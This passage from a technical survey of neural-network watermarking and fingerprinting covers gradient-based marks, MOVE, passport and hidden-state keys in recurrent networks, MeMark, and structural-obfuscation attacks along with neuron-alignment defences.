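Suppose there are four parts, and the probabilities with each one hidden are 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the regression finds a weight for each part so that, whichever part is hidden, the weights of the other three add up to the observed probability. The solution is −0.1, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.5. A part gets a 1 if hiding it lowers the probability noticeably, so the mark is 0101. GradSigns changes a single value by a tiny amount and EaaW removes a whole region, but both measure how the output responds to a change in the input. Shao and colleagues describe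 the EaaW mark as written into the sign of the secret image's gradient.

By default, EaaW needs 64 queries for a 64-bit mark, compared with 19,250 for GradSigns on CIFAR-10. It also holds more bits. Shao and colleagues embedded 1,024 bits in an 18-layer residual network and read at least 98.9% of them correctly. The network's accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 to 3.5 on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. In GPT-2, an early language model, they hid words instead of image regions and embedded up to 128 bits. The longest mark raised the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts the next word, from 43.3 to 51.1 on one collection of text.

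EaaW can work even when the service reports only class names, but it needs more masked copies. The verifier records whether the model still classifies each copy correctly. With 256 masked copies, the verifier recovered only 57% of the bits in a 256-bit mark, but with 4,096 copies in both embedding and reading, it recovered 94.5%.

When a copier embedded a second EaaW mark, about 90% of the owner's bits remained readable in both the image network and GPT-2. The second mark was also largely readable, with 82% of its bits correct in the image network and 88% in GPT-2.

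The risk of false matches is harder to judge. In the image tests, the watermark was a picture of the letters "AI" rather than a random string, and neighbouring regions of an image tend to affect a network in similar ways. In one unmarked network, only 43% of 1,024 bits matched. Independent coin flips would stray that far from 50% less than once in 100,000 attempts, so the bits were not independent. Another unmarked network matched 152 of 256 bits, enough to count as a match under the 0.3% limit that Aramoon and colleagues use. Shao and colleagues use a chi-squared test of association instead, and the same network narrowly avoided a false match under that test, with a p-value of 0.012 against a limit of 0.01. Using random bits as the watermark would avoid much of this problem.

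### Estimating gradients from text

A word cannot be changed by 0.0001 the way a pixel can, because words are discrete. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead replace words with others of similar meaning. Their method, ZeroPrint, is a fingerprint, so the owner compares two models without embedding anything.

ZeroPrint takes two programming exercises, makes four altered versions of each, and sends all ten prompts to the model 20 times each, for 200 queries in total. A separate network converts the prompts and answers into vectors. Regression then estimates how the answer vectors change with the prompt vectors, which gives a rough matrix of gradients. If two models have strongly correlated matrices, one probably derives from the other.

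ZeroPrint's signal is weak. On a benchmark of 149 models, it scored a related pair higher than an unrelated pair about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 37% of the related pairs, while REEF, a fingerprint that uses a model's internal activations, detected 63%. ZeroPrint still did better overall than the four other black-box fingerprints tested. An owner who embeds a mark might get a stronger signal, since training can push the gradients in a chosen direction, but ZeroPrint does not test that.

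Shao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer gradients to outputs. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation allows one to estimate an unknown number. For a single neuron with output Y = f(wx + k) and input gradient D = w·f′(wx + k), they derive

I_D(w) ≥ (c₁² / (2w²c₂²σ²) + 4) · I_Y(w)

where c₁ and c₂ are the first and second derivatives of f at k, and σ² is the variance of the input. The gradient thus carries at least four times as much information about the weight w. In the approximation behind the formula, w affects only the spread of the outputs, while it affects both the spread and the average of the gradients.

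However, the calculation treats the input as random and unseen, but a verifier chooses the input and could often work out w from the output of such a neuron. The formula also covers only one neuron, and a language model has a great many. The calculation makes the preference for gradients plausible, but the benchmark is better evidence for it.

### MOVE: teaching a network a painted style

Like radioactive data, *MOVE* (2022) starts with the training images. Li, Zhu and colleagues designed its mark to remain detectable after a thief trains a new network on the original network's outputs. They had already described a version that needs the model file in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2022), and *MOVE* adds one that works through queries. The journal version, cited in *FIT-Print* (2025), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine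 Intelligence* in 2025.

Two failures of earlier methods motivated the design. Li and colleagues trained a network with a backdoor, which made it give a prescribed answer whenever an image had a white square in one corner. The square worked every time in the original network but only 3.8% of the time in a copy made by distillation. They also tried dataset inference, which checks whether a suspect model has learned features of the owner's private data. It wrongly flagged networks trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10 as stolen, presumably because networks learn similar features from similar photographs.

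The owner therefore needs a feature that an honest developer's training data would not contain. MOVE uses a style-transfer network to make 10% of the training photographs look like oil paintings. A restyled photograph of a truck keeps the label "truck". The owner trains the protected model on the mixed set and a second, clean model on the original photographs.

The repainted images barely affect the network's answers, so the owner needs a more sensitive way to detect their influence. For each repainted image x′ with label y, the owner computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight and keeps only the signs:

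g(x′) = sgn(∇_θ L(x′, y))

Here θ stands for the weights. The meta-classifier, as Li and colleagues call it, learns to output +1 for sign vectors from the marked model and −1 for those from the clean one. MOVE uses gradients only to look for a style that the network learned from its data, whereas GradSigns embeds its bits in a gradient. MOVE's result is also a yes or no rather than a string of bits.

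The classifier takes one sign per weight as input, so the suspect model must have the same architecture as the owner's. Otherwise, the owner has to train another model with the suspect's architecture.

### The hypothesis test and its results

The verifier runs ten repainted images through the suspect model and the clean one, and gives the sign vectors to the classifier. Let μ_S and μ_B be the probabilities that the classifier outputs +1 for the suspect and clean models. The null hypothesis is μ_S = μ_B, and the alternative is μ_S > μ_B. A paired t-test compares the two models image by image, and Li and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of theft.

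For example, if the suspect scores 0.5 higher on average over ten images and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the test statistic is 0.5 / (0.15/√10) ≈ 10.5. The p-value is then about one in a million.

When the verifier doesn't have the model file, MOVE replaces the gradient with the change in predicted probabilities between a photograph and its repainted version. A single change contains too little information to train a good classifier, so Li and colleagues add a mirrored copy and three shifted copies of each repainted image and join the five results. If the suspect model has ten classes, the classifier receives 50 numbers per image. The test uses 100 images and needs about 600 queries, far fewer than GradSigns. The suspect model can have any architecture.

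The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The score is μ_S − μ_B.

| Suspect model | Score from gradients | p-value | Score from queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | 0.97 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.84 | 10⁻⁷⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.50 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Distilled with the training data | 0.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.54 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Distilled without any data | 0.52 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.39 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Trained on the victim's probabilities | 0.54 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 | 10⁻⁶ |
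| Trained on the victim's labels | 0.52 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.07 | 10⁻³ |
| Not stolen | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

MOVE gave the correct result in every row, and did so again on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. None of the four other methods did this. The backdoor-style marks missed most of the copies made with further training, and dataset inference identified the network that was not a copy as stolen.

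The query test gives smaller p-values mainly because it uses ten times as many images, so the scores are the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, gradients scored higher than queries for five of the six kinds of copy, but on ImageNet queries scored higher. The weight gradient was therefore not consistently better evidence, even though it requires the model file.

### What the p-values leave open

MOVE's t-test measures how consistently the suspect differs from one particular clean model across a set of images. Two innocent networks may also differ consistently, so a p-value of 10⁻⁷ does not mean that MOVE would flag one innocent network in ten million as stolen. Estimating that rate would require testing many innocent networks. In the main tests, Li and colleagues report only one per dataset, and describe it only as a model that was not stolen from the victim.

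The gradient classifier learned from just two networks, so it may have learned to recognise the clean one instead of the painted style. It would then score any other network at around 0.5, which could also explain why five of the six copies in the table scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Distillation adds to this concern. The classifier compares gradient signs position by position, but there is no reason to expect a newly trained network to put a feature in the same neurons as the victim did. Labels alone should also convey little about a painted style. The copy trained only on labels accordingly had a low query score of 0.07, but its gradient score was as high as those of the other copies.

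Two results suggest that the classifier was not just undecided about the modified copies. The innocent network scored zero, whereas an undecided classifier should have given it about 0.5 too. With a different style image, the modified copies scored from 0.21 to 0.74 rather than clustering near 0.5. The result would be convincing if several clean networks, trained from different starting weights, also all scored near zero.

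Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter. Using the gradients instead of their signs reduced the score for a fine-tuned copy from 0.50 to 0.04. When they replaced the painted style with a white patch, the method could no longer detect the distilled CIFAR-10 copy (p = 0.17). They suggest that a style works better because networks learn textures easily and a style covers the whole picture. Repainted test images worked about as well as repainted training images, so the method does not depend on the network memorising particular pictures.

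### Why Li and colleagues call it harmless

In the MOVE paper, "harmless" means that the mark creates no new security risk and that the marked model predicts much like one trained on clean data. A backdoor fails this standard. If a network classifies every image with a white square as a cat, anyone who discovers the square can force that answer, including in the owner's own products. MOVE changes no labels, so a repainted truck is still labeled a truck and there is no hidden trigger to discover.

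The effect on accuracy was small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.99% with the repainted images and 91.79% without them. On ImageNet, it fell from 82.4% to 80.4%, but that test set had only 1,000 images, so the difference is 20 images and could be chance.

Because a harmless mark leaves the model's answers the same as a clean model's, Li and colleagues rule out reading the mark from the predicted classes alone. Like GradSigns, MOVE needs the class probabilities.

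Some attacks weakened the evidence. When a thief stole the model using its output probabilities and then distilled the copy into another network, the p-value from gradients rose to 0.01, the limit. Fine-tuning stolen copies on up to 20% of the original training images also raised the p-values, but they stayed below 0.01. Three tools for finding backdoors did not detect the style, as expected, because they look for a small pattern that forces one answer. A thief who knows about MOVE would be more likely to retrain the copy on pictures in many styles, and the tests do not include this.

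More seriously, the method does not work on models fine-tuned from a large pre-trained one, according to *Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares three authors with MOVE. Such a model already has robust general features, which keep it from learning the painted style well enough during fine-tuning. Most specialised vision models now start from a pre-trained one, so this limit excludes many of the models owners would want to protect. *Holmes* drops both the painted style and the gradients. It leaves the owner's model unmarked and compares its outputs with those of two deliberately altered versions, to isolate what the model learned from its own private data.

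## Keys in the hidden state of recurrent networks

GradSigns and MOVE help an owner recognise a stolen model, but the thief can still use it. Some schemes for recurrent networks are also designed to make the model useless without a key. *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell* (Lim, Chan and colleagues, 2020) mixes a key into the hidden state of an image-captioning network. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Tan, Wong and Chan, 2022) uses a key to control how much of the hidden state passes from one step to the next. Both schemes also encode bits in the signs of hidden-state values, where a verifier can read them.

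### How a change to the hidden state spreads

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. Lim and Tan both work with the LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries two vectors forward, a memory cell c and a hidden state h:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and g_t is the new content. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t contain numbers between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much of the old memory stays, how much new content enters, and how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. The network computes g_t and the gates from the current input x_t and the previous hidden state h_{t−1}. For example, the forget gate is f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f).

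In an LSTM, a change to the hidden state h_{t−1} alters the gates and the new content, which in turn alter the memory cell c_t and the hidden state h_t used in the next step. The memory cell also passes changes on directly. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of a change to the cell remains after ten steps (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A network that generates text also reads its own previous word at each step, so one wrong word can lead to more. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has no separate memory cell but passes changes on in much the same way.

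### Passport layers: a network that needs its secret

The idea of making a network depend on a key came from image classifiers. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Digital Passport*, added layers that give the right output only when the user supplies a secret "passport". A passport layer follows a convolution, multiplies each channel by a scale γ and adds a shift β. An ordinary network stores such numbers in its file, but here it computes them from its filters W and the two parts of the passport, P_γ and P_β:

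output = γ·(W * x) + β, with γ = Avg(W * P_γ) and β = Avg(W * P_β)

The star stands for convolution. Suppose a filter has two weights, 2 and −1. The passport (0.6, 0.2) then gives a scale of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The false passport (0.2, 0.6) gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the channel shrinks to a fifth of its size and changes sign. When this happens in hundreds of channels, the later layers cannot process their inputs correctly.

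*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) reports more tests by the same researchers. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network was 94.62% accurate with the right passport, against 94.85% for an ordinary network. With random passports, accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. An attacker with the training data could freeze the filters and search directly for working scales and shifts, but this restored accuracy to only 70%. The same attack on AlexNet, an older design, reached 84%.

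Unlike Uchida's secret matrix, a passport is used by the network to perform its task, so a false passport is supposed to ruin accuracy, whereas a forged matrix does not affect it. However, *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) describes how to construct substitute passports that keep accuracy close to the original level, which weakens this protection. *Steganographic Passport* (2024) and *CHIP* (2025) add credentials for individual users and further defences against forgery.

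Fan and colleagues also had to decide who would hold the passport. If customers receive it with the network, they must keep it secret and use it every time they run the network, which slows the network down by about 10%. Alternatively, the owner can train the network to work both with and without the passport layers, and ship the version without them. This doesn't slow the network down, but it more than doubles the training time and lets a thief run the shipped version without a passport.

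### A key in an image-captioning network

Lim and colleagues tried passport layers on a captioning network and found that they barely worked. They then moved the secret into the LSTM. Their captioner is a simplified version of a well-known model called *Show, Attend and Tell*. A convolutional network turns the picture into a set of features, and an LSTM with 512 hidden numbers writes the caption one word at a time. Before each step, the network replaces the previous hidden state with either

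K + h_{t−1} or K ⊙ h_{t−1}

The key K has 512 entries, each +1 or −1. Multiplying the hidden state by K reverses the sign of every value whose corresponding entry in K is −1. Adding K also changes the hidden state substantially, because an LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1. The owner makes the key by converting a text string into bits and scrambling them with a random vector. Without the scrambling, the letters A and C would give keys that differ in only one entry.

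The signature uses a separate training loss, which Lim and colleagues took from the passport work:

L = Σᵢ max(m − sᵢhᵢ, 0)

Here sᵢ is the sign the owner wants for hidden number i, and m is a small margin. With a margin of 0.1 and a desired positive sign, a hidden number of 0.3 adds nothing to the loss, while −0.2 adds 0.3. To read the signature, the verifier runs a picture through the captioner and compares the signs of the hidden numbers with the owner's chosen signs.

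The signature is much less secret than an input-dependent carrier could make it. Training pushes the hidden numbers towards the same signs for all ordinary pictures, so only their sizes are free to vary. Reading the signature takes no secret picture, so a copier could run some photographs and look for numbers that never change sign. Lim and colleagues also describe a separate black-box mark, in which secret trigger pictures produce prescribed captions.

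The table gives CIDEr-D scores on two collections of captioned photographs, MS-COCO and the smaller Flickr30k. CIDEr-D measures how closely a generated caption agrees with captions that people wrote for the same picture.

| Captioner | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.30 | 41.80 |
| Passport layers, right passport | 84.45 | 28.22 |
| Passport layers, forged passport | 83.00 | 26.50 |
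| Added key, right key | 91.40 | 40.07 |
| Multiplied key, right key | 91.60 | 40.17 |

The passport layers lowered the scores a lot, but a forged passport lowered them only a little further. The captioner had apparently learned to work largely without its passport. The hidden-state key lowered the score by 3% to 4%. When the key was multiplied with the hidden state and a quarter of its entries were wrong, the MS-COCO score fell by almost half. Many captions became very short or repeated phrases such as "a man and a man". When the key was added to the hidden state, forging it made captions average 20 words instead of nine.

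The protection was weaker in two stronger captioners, Up-Down and SCST. Each scored about 111 on MS-COCO without a key and 102 with the right one, a loss of more than 8%. With a forged key, Up-Down scored 84.33 and SCST 90.53, so a thief could still get captions from SCST nearly as good as the unprotected baseline's in the table. These versions add a forged key to the picture's features instead of the hidden state. Some of the drop in score with a forged key therefore came from this switch, and the scores don't show how much the hidden state contributed.

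### What survived pruning and fine-tuning

After Lim and colleagues pruned 60% of the captioner's weights, more than 91% of the signature was still correct on MS-COCO and more than 84% on Flickr30k. Fine-tuning did more damage: when they took a captioner trained on one dataset and fine-tuned it on the other, only 70% to 73% of the signature survived. They list this as a limitation and rely on the key as the remaining proof.

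The surviving signs could still be strong evidence. If the owner had drawn all 512 at random, an unrelated captioner would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of matching 70% of them. But Lim and colleagues suggest using a readable string such as the owner's name, whose bits are not random, so a verifier would need to test unmarked captioners to find out how many signs they match.

In the harshest test, an attacker who had the original data and knew the key, the signature and the training procedure retrained the captioner with a new key and a new signature, and so no longer needed the owner's key. On MS-COCO, the captioner with a multiplied key still scored 89.6, two points less than before, and 68% of the old signature remained. This attack goes beyond the usual threat model, but Lim and colleagues conclude that owners would have to keep the training procedure secret as well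 as the key.

### Computing a gate from the key

Tan and colleagues point out that Lim's key applies the same shift or scale to the hidden state at every step. Their own scheme, Gatekeeper, uses a key that is itself a sequence, such as a sentence turned into a list of word vectors. The network reads the key alongside the input, using the same weights for both, and computes an extra gate at each step:

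gk_t = σ(W_k k_t + U_k h^k_{t−1} + b_k)

h_t ← gk_t ⊙ h_t, and in an LSTM also c_t ← gk_t ⊙ c_t

Here k_t is the key's value at step t, and h^k_{t−1} is the hidden state after the network has read the key up to the previous step. Gatekeeper adds no weights. It reuses the forget gate's weights as W_k, U_k and b_k in an LSTM, and the reset gate's weights in a GRU. Training brings the extra gate's values close to 1 for the genuine key, so the hidden state passes through almost unchanged. A counterfeit key produces lower values, which shrink parts of the state.

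A network with two hidden numbers and no LSTM gates is enough to compare the schemes. Suppose each step halves the old state and adds the input. The state starts at (0.4, 0.8), and the inputs are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). Lim's multiplied key acts on the old state before each update, while Gatekeeper's gate acts on the new state afterwards.

The network computes that gate by reading the key with the same halving rule, starting from a hidden state of zero, and setting gk_t = σ(2k_t + 2h^k_{t−1}). In this example, the two steps of the genuine key are (1.5, 2) and (1, 0), and those of the counterfeit are (−0.5, 1) and (1, −2). At step 1, the first number in the gate is σ(3) = 0.95 with the genuine key and σ(−1) = 0.27 with the counterfeit.

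| Key | Factor at step 1 | State after step 1 | Factor at step 2 | State after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.80, 0.60) | – | (0.60, 0.70) |
| Lim, true | (1, −1) | (0.80, −0.20) | (1, −1) | (0.60, 0.50) |
| Lim, false | (−1, −1) | (0.40, −0.20) | (−1, −1) | (0.00, 0.50) |
| Gatekeeper, genuine | (0.95, 0.98) | (0.76, 0.59) | (0.99, 0.98) | (0.58, 0.68) |
| Gatekeeper, counterfeit | (0.27, 0.88) | (0.22, 0.53) | (0.73, 0.12) | (0.22, 0.08) |

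Lim's true key also changes the states, but the rest of the network is trained to work with the changed states. The false key causes the same error at both steps. Gatekeeper's false key mainly suppresses the first number at step 1 and the second at step 2.

The constant factor is a weakness because the network's weights can absorb it. In the example, halving a number after reversing its sign is the same as multiplying it by −0.5. Someone with the true key can therefore put −0.5 in the network and throw the key away. In an LSTM, the added key enters each gate as

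U(h_{t−1} + K) + b = U h_{t−1} + (b + UK)

so replacing b with b + UK removes the key without changing the output. A multiplied key disappears in the same way if the user reverses the signs of the matching columns of U. A dishonest customer could then pass on a captioner that works for everyone.

Gatekeeper's factors change from step to step, so fixed weights cannot absorb them exactly. But they depend only on the key and the weights, so someone with the key could compute the gates once and store them in the program as a table.

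### How Gatekeeper performed

Tan and colleagues tested three tasks: sorting questions into six types (TREC-6), translating English sentences into French (WMT14), and recognising handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels. They measured translation quality with the BLEU score. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the question and digit tasks. Scores with counterfeit keys are averages over 50 keys. The LSTM and GRU used for the question task read each question in both directions.

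| Task and network | Unprotected | Protected, no key | Genuine key | Counterfeit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LSTM | 87.88 | 86.16 | 86.21 | 75.78 |
| Questions, GRU | 88.48 | 86.05 | 86.79 | 83.76 |
| Translation, GRU (BLEU) | 29.33 | 29.11 | 29.15 | 13.62 |
| Digits, LSTM | 98.38 | 98.17 | 98.18 | 18.37 |
| Digits, GRU | 98.36 | 97.97 | 97.95 | 21.15 |

A counterfeit key made the digit networks nearly useless but lowered the question-sorting GRU's score by only 3 points. A gap that small is a poor test of ownership. Sample translations made with a counterfeit key often began correctly and became worse towards the end, which fits the explanation that errors build up through the hidden state.

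The column without a key matters most for controlling use. In these tests, the owner trained each network to work both with and without the Gatekeeper gate, then shipped it without the key, as in the second passport arrangement. A thief can therefore leave the gate off and get almost the full performance. Tan and colleagues also describe, but did not test, an arrangement in which customers receive the key and need it to run the network. Even then, if the gate's genuine values stay close to 1, a thief could try replacing them with 1.

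The signature is stored in the signs of the first hidden state the network computes from the key, one bit per hidden unit. The translation network has 1,000 hidden units, enough for 125 characters of text. Every bit remained correct after fine-tuning. Pruning 40% of the translation network's weights left nearly 90% of the signature correct but reduced the BLEU score to zero.

Tan and colleagues also embedded a second key with the same method. The original signature stayed intact, and the translation score with the original key fell only from 29.15 to 29.04. But the new key also worked, and they admit that two people could then plausibly claim the model. They suggest using the signature to decide between them, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Each signature belongs to the hidden state produced by its own key, so an attacker can add a second signature without disturbing the first.

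### Signs that a copier can reverse

Both papers argue that a thief cannot replace the signature without ruining the model. When Lim and colleagues reversed 10% of the signs, the caption score fell by at least 10% to 15%. Tan and colleagues altered 40% of the signature, and the translation score dropped from 29.15 to 2.27.

A careful attacker could avoid this damage. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating the weights and bias that produce one entry of g_t flips that entry's sign. If the attacker also negates the unit's starting value, the unit's memory and hidden number have the opposite sign at every step. The attacker then negates every weight that multiplies the hidden number. For Lim's added key, the matching entry of K must also change sign. The output is unchanged, but one bit of the signature is wrong. A similar change works in a GRU. The published tests changed the signs without these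 corrections, so they show only that the network depends on its hidden state being consistent with its weights.

### The cost and the age of the tests

Lim's key raised the training time on MS-COCO only from 20 hours 10 minutes to 20 hours 31 minutes and did not noticeably change captioning speed. Gatekeeper roughly doubled the training time for translation and quadrupled it for the two smaller tasks, because the network has to learn to work with and without the key.

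Tan and colleagues tested network designs that were already old. Their translation model follows a 2014 design, with a vocabulary of 15,000 words, and they limited English sentences to 15 words. The LSTMs in Lim's captioners are similarly small. Language models have since grown far larger, and most are now transformers rather than recurrent networks. Neither paper shows whether a key would still disrupt a large model trained on much more varied text.

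### A mark in a newer recurrent language model

Riaño and colleagues cite both schemes as predecessors of MeMark, which they tested on larger and more recent recurrent networks. Each MeMark bit records whether one spiking neuron's electrical charge reaches the firing threshold at one step. The neuron gradually loses charge and gains more from incoming pulses, so its charge at each step depends on earlier steps, as a hidden state does. Users never supply a key, so the mark identifies copies without limiting their use.

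The embedding loss depends on how far a neuron's charge is from the firing threshold. When Riaño and colleagues trained on the pulse itself, which is either present or absent, about half the bits were wrong because the optimiser had no information about whether a neuron was getting closer to firing.

The neuron's memory also limits where the bits can be placed, because when two bits use the same neuron at nearby steps, the first charge influences the second. In a small four-layer recurrent network, the embedding loss averaged 0.0033 when both bits were the same and 0.0186 when they were opposite. Opposite bits were harder to embed in 23 of 24 comparisons. The network still held a 128-bit mark without error when the positions were chosen at random.

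The largest test used SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 215.4 million parameters. Riaño and colleagues marked 20 copies, each with its own 64-bit key and a secret input of 64 random tokens. They read 55 to 62 bits of each key correctly, so all 20 copies passed the threshold of 51. Replacing the output layer had no effect on the mark. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, far fewer than the 2,000 used to embed each mark, the worst copy still had 53 correct bits. Pruning 90% of the weights changed none of the bits, but it raised the loss on new text from about 5 to 46, which made the model useless.

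Unlike Lim's signature, MeMark's bits appear only for a secret input. With ordinary text or random tokens, the states of the small network agreed with the owner's bits 51.6% of the time, close to chance. An attacker who didn't know the chosen neurons could still weaken the mark by pushing every neuron's charge towards its threshold. This did little harm to the small network but made only 6.25% of the bits wrong, too few to defeat verification.

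State-space models such as Mamba, a newer family of recurrent language models, also carry a state of fixed size from token to token. No one seems to have published an ownership mark designed for that state yet. MeMark cannot read a mark from it directly, because these models have no firing threshold. But the threshold may not be essential. In another test on the small network, Riaño and colleagues kept the charges for both 0 and 1 below the firing threshold and separated them with an artificial boundary, and every bit was still readable. A mark in a state-space model could use a similar boundary, which the owner would have to store as part of the key.

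## Changes to the model that defeat the read-out

A MeMark key lists the neurons that carry the bits, so it works only while those neurons keep their places in the model file. A copier can move them with a function-preserving change, which rewrites the network's internals but leaves its output the same for every input. A mark is safe from all such changes only if the verifier reads it from what the network computes rather than from how the network is written down.

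### Three neurons in a different order

Suppose a marked layer has three neurons whose average activations on the trigger images are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). A neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2, 1 and −1 and adds the results, giving 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The owner's matrix has the columns (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Multiplying the activations by this matrix gives 0.7 and −0.4, which the verifier reads as a 1 and a 0.

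The copier then moves the first neuron to the end of the layer, along with its outgoing weight. The activations become (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the outgoing weights become (1, −1, 2), and the next layer still gets 0.2 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 1.5. But the matrix now gives −0.3 and 0.7, so the verifier reads a 0 and a 1. Both bits are wrong, although every neuron does what it did before. The number of possible orders for a layer of 512 neurons has over 1,100 digits, so a verifier could never try them all.

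Rescaling can have the same effect. If the copier multiplies the second neuron's output by 5 and divides its outgoing weight by 5, the original activations become (0.9, 1.0, 0.5). The first product falls to −0.1, which flips that bit too.

Keeping the trigger images secret gives no protection here, because the copier doesn't need to know them. Marks in the weights are equally vulnerable. Uchida's averaging removes the effect of reordering the filters in the marked layer, but reordering the previous layer's filters rearranges the numbers inside every filter of the marked layer, and therefore the averaged vector.

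The weakness comes from reading a vector position by position, which a static scheme can avoid. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) presents a mark in certain frequency components of the filters, which change predictably when someone reorders or rescales the weights. In tests on AlexNet with four image datasets, the verifier detected the mark every time after the filters were randomly reordered.

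### Why input gradients stay the same

Let f be the marked network and g a rewritten copy, with g(x) = f(x) for every input x. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the network's output and the correct label y, then

L_g(x, y) = ℓ(g(x), y) = ℓ(f(x), y) = L_f(x, y) for every x,

and therefore ∇ₓL_g(x, y) = ∇ₓL_f(x, y).

The second line follows because a derivative depends only on a function's values, and the two losses have the same values everywhere. GradSigns computes its bits from these gradients, so no change that exactly preserves the model's function can alter the bits. The proof also covers reordering, which Aramoon and colleagues did not test.

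The proof requires equal outputs for every input. A copy that only matches the original's accuracy, or its predicted class for each test image, can have quite different gradients. Rounding also makes the outputs of real copies differ very slightly. When Riaño and colleagues reordered all 128 channels of a small recurrent network, its raw output scores changed by at most 0.0000029.

Any mark that a verifier reads from the model's answers alone, including EaaW, BlackMarks and the query version of MOVE, has the same protection. The version of MOVE that needs the model file does not, because reordering the neurons also reorders the entries of the weight gradient. Rescaling by a positive factor does not affect this version, because MOVE keeps only the signs of those entries.

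### Keys and extractors tied to positions

The signature in Lim's captioner is a list of signs, one for each value in the hidden state. If someone reorders those values, the verifier compares each sign with the wrong value, and only about half will match if half the signs are positive. The captioner also needs a key to work, with one entry for each hidden value. A dishonest customer could reorder the key along with the network and keep a working captioner that the owner's original key no longer fits. Reordering would not let a thief without the key use the captioner.

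The owner's key still works in Gatekeeper after the hidden units are reordered, because the key enters the network through the same weights as ordinary input, so the gate is reordered in the same way. But reordering can break the signature, because the verifier reads the hidden units in a fixed order.

A trained extractor can still depend on the positions of the activations. DICTION's extractor has separate weights for each activation, learned with the activations in one particular order. ActiveMark's decoder reads the model's final embedding, which an exact change does not alter. But the encoder has to replace one specific channel partway through the model, and after a reordering it would replace a different one.

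An owner could sort the activations before giving them to the extractor, much as RIGA sorts weights for its detector. Sorting would cancel the effect of reordering the neurons but not of rescaling their activations, and it would discard which neuron produced each activation.

### Nine schemes after a change of structure

Yan, Pan and colleagues tested nine published white-box schemes against structural changes in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023). Five put the mark in the weights, two use passports, and the other two are DeepSigns and Lim's hidden-state signature. The researchers mainly added neurons that together had no effect on the output, then disguised them by reordering and rescaling. The attack required no training, data or knowledge of the mark.

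Verification failed for all nine schemes, though every network performed exactly as well as before. The DeepSigns network kept its accuracy of 89.94%, but the bit error rate rose from zero to 47.59%. In the captioner, two versions of the change produced error rates of 56.95% and 52.60%. In most cases, increasing the number of neurons by less than 5% was enough.

Most of the verification programs could not run at all, because the extra neurons made the vector too long for the owner's matrix. Yan and colleagues therefore added a step that discarded the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was back to its original size. Even then, the recovered bits were close to random for most schemes. The result is less clear for a scheme that hides a QR code in the pattern of pruned weights. The paper reports that the code was badly distorted, but also describes the mark as robust once the verifier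 handles the change in size.

Yan and colleagues also considered a verifier who knows how the attack works and removes the added neurons. The bit error rate stayed above 50% for all nine schemes, because removing those neurons does not restore the scale of the remaining ones. They concluded that the verifier could recover the watermark only if it also had the original marked model for comparison.

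### Finding the neurons again

An owner normally has the original model. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, had already proposed restoring the neurons to the order they had when the owner embedded the mark and then reading the mark as usual.

Riaño and colleagues recovered MeMark watermarks after channel reordering by comparing how neurons behave. Reordering the channels of SpikeGPT left an average of 32.6 correct bits out of 64, about what guessing would give, and none of the 20 keys passed verification. They then ran ordinary inputs through the suspect model and the owner's protected copy, and paired the channels that responded most alike. After they updated the key's positions to match, the average returned to 59.4 bits, the same as before the reordering, and all 20 keys passed.

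The pairing uses neither the secret input nor the owner's bits, so the channel order cannot be chosen to make the mark appear. As a check, Riaño and colleagues aligned an unrelated network the same way and got a BER of 53.1%. On the small recurrent network, matching 128 channels took about 13 seconds.

The method also worked after more complex changes. When the researchers duplicated every channel in the small network and shuffled the resulting 256, direct reading gave a BER of 56.2%, and matching brought it back to zero. When they combined reordering with fine-tuning or with pruning of up to 90% of the weights, the BER after recovery was at most 3.1%. Rescaling is less of a problem for spiking networks, because scaling a layer without its firing thresholds changes the network's output, while scaling them together preserves both the output and the mark.

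### Restoring the structure before reading

In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (March 2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues respond directly to the 2023 result with CANON, which tries to undo the structural change so that existing verification programs can run again.

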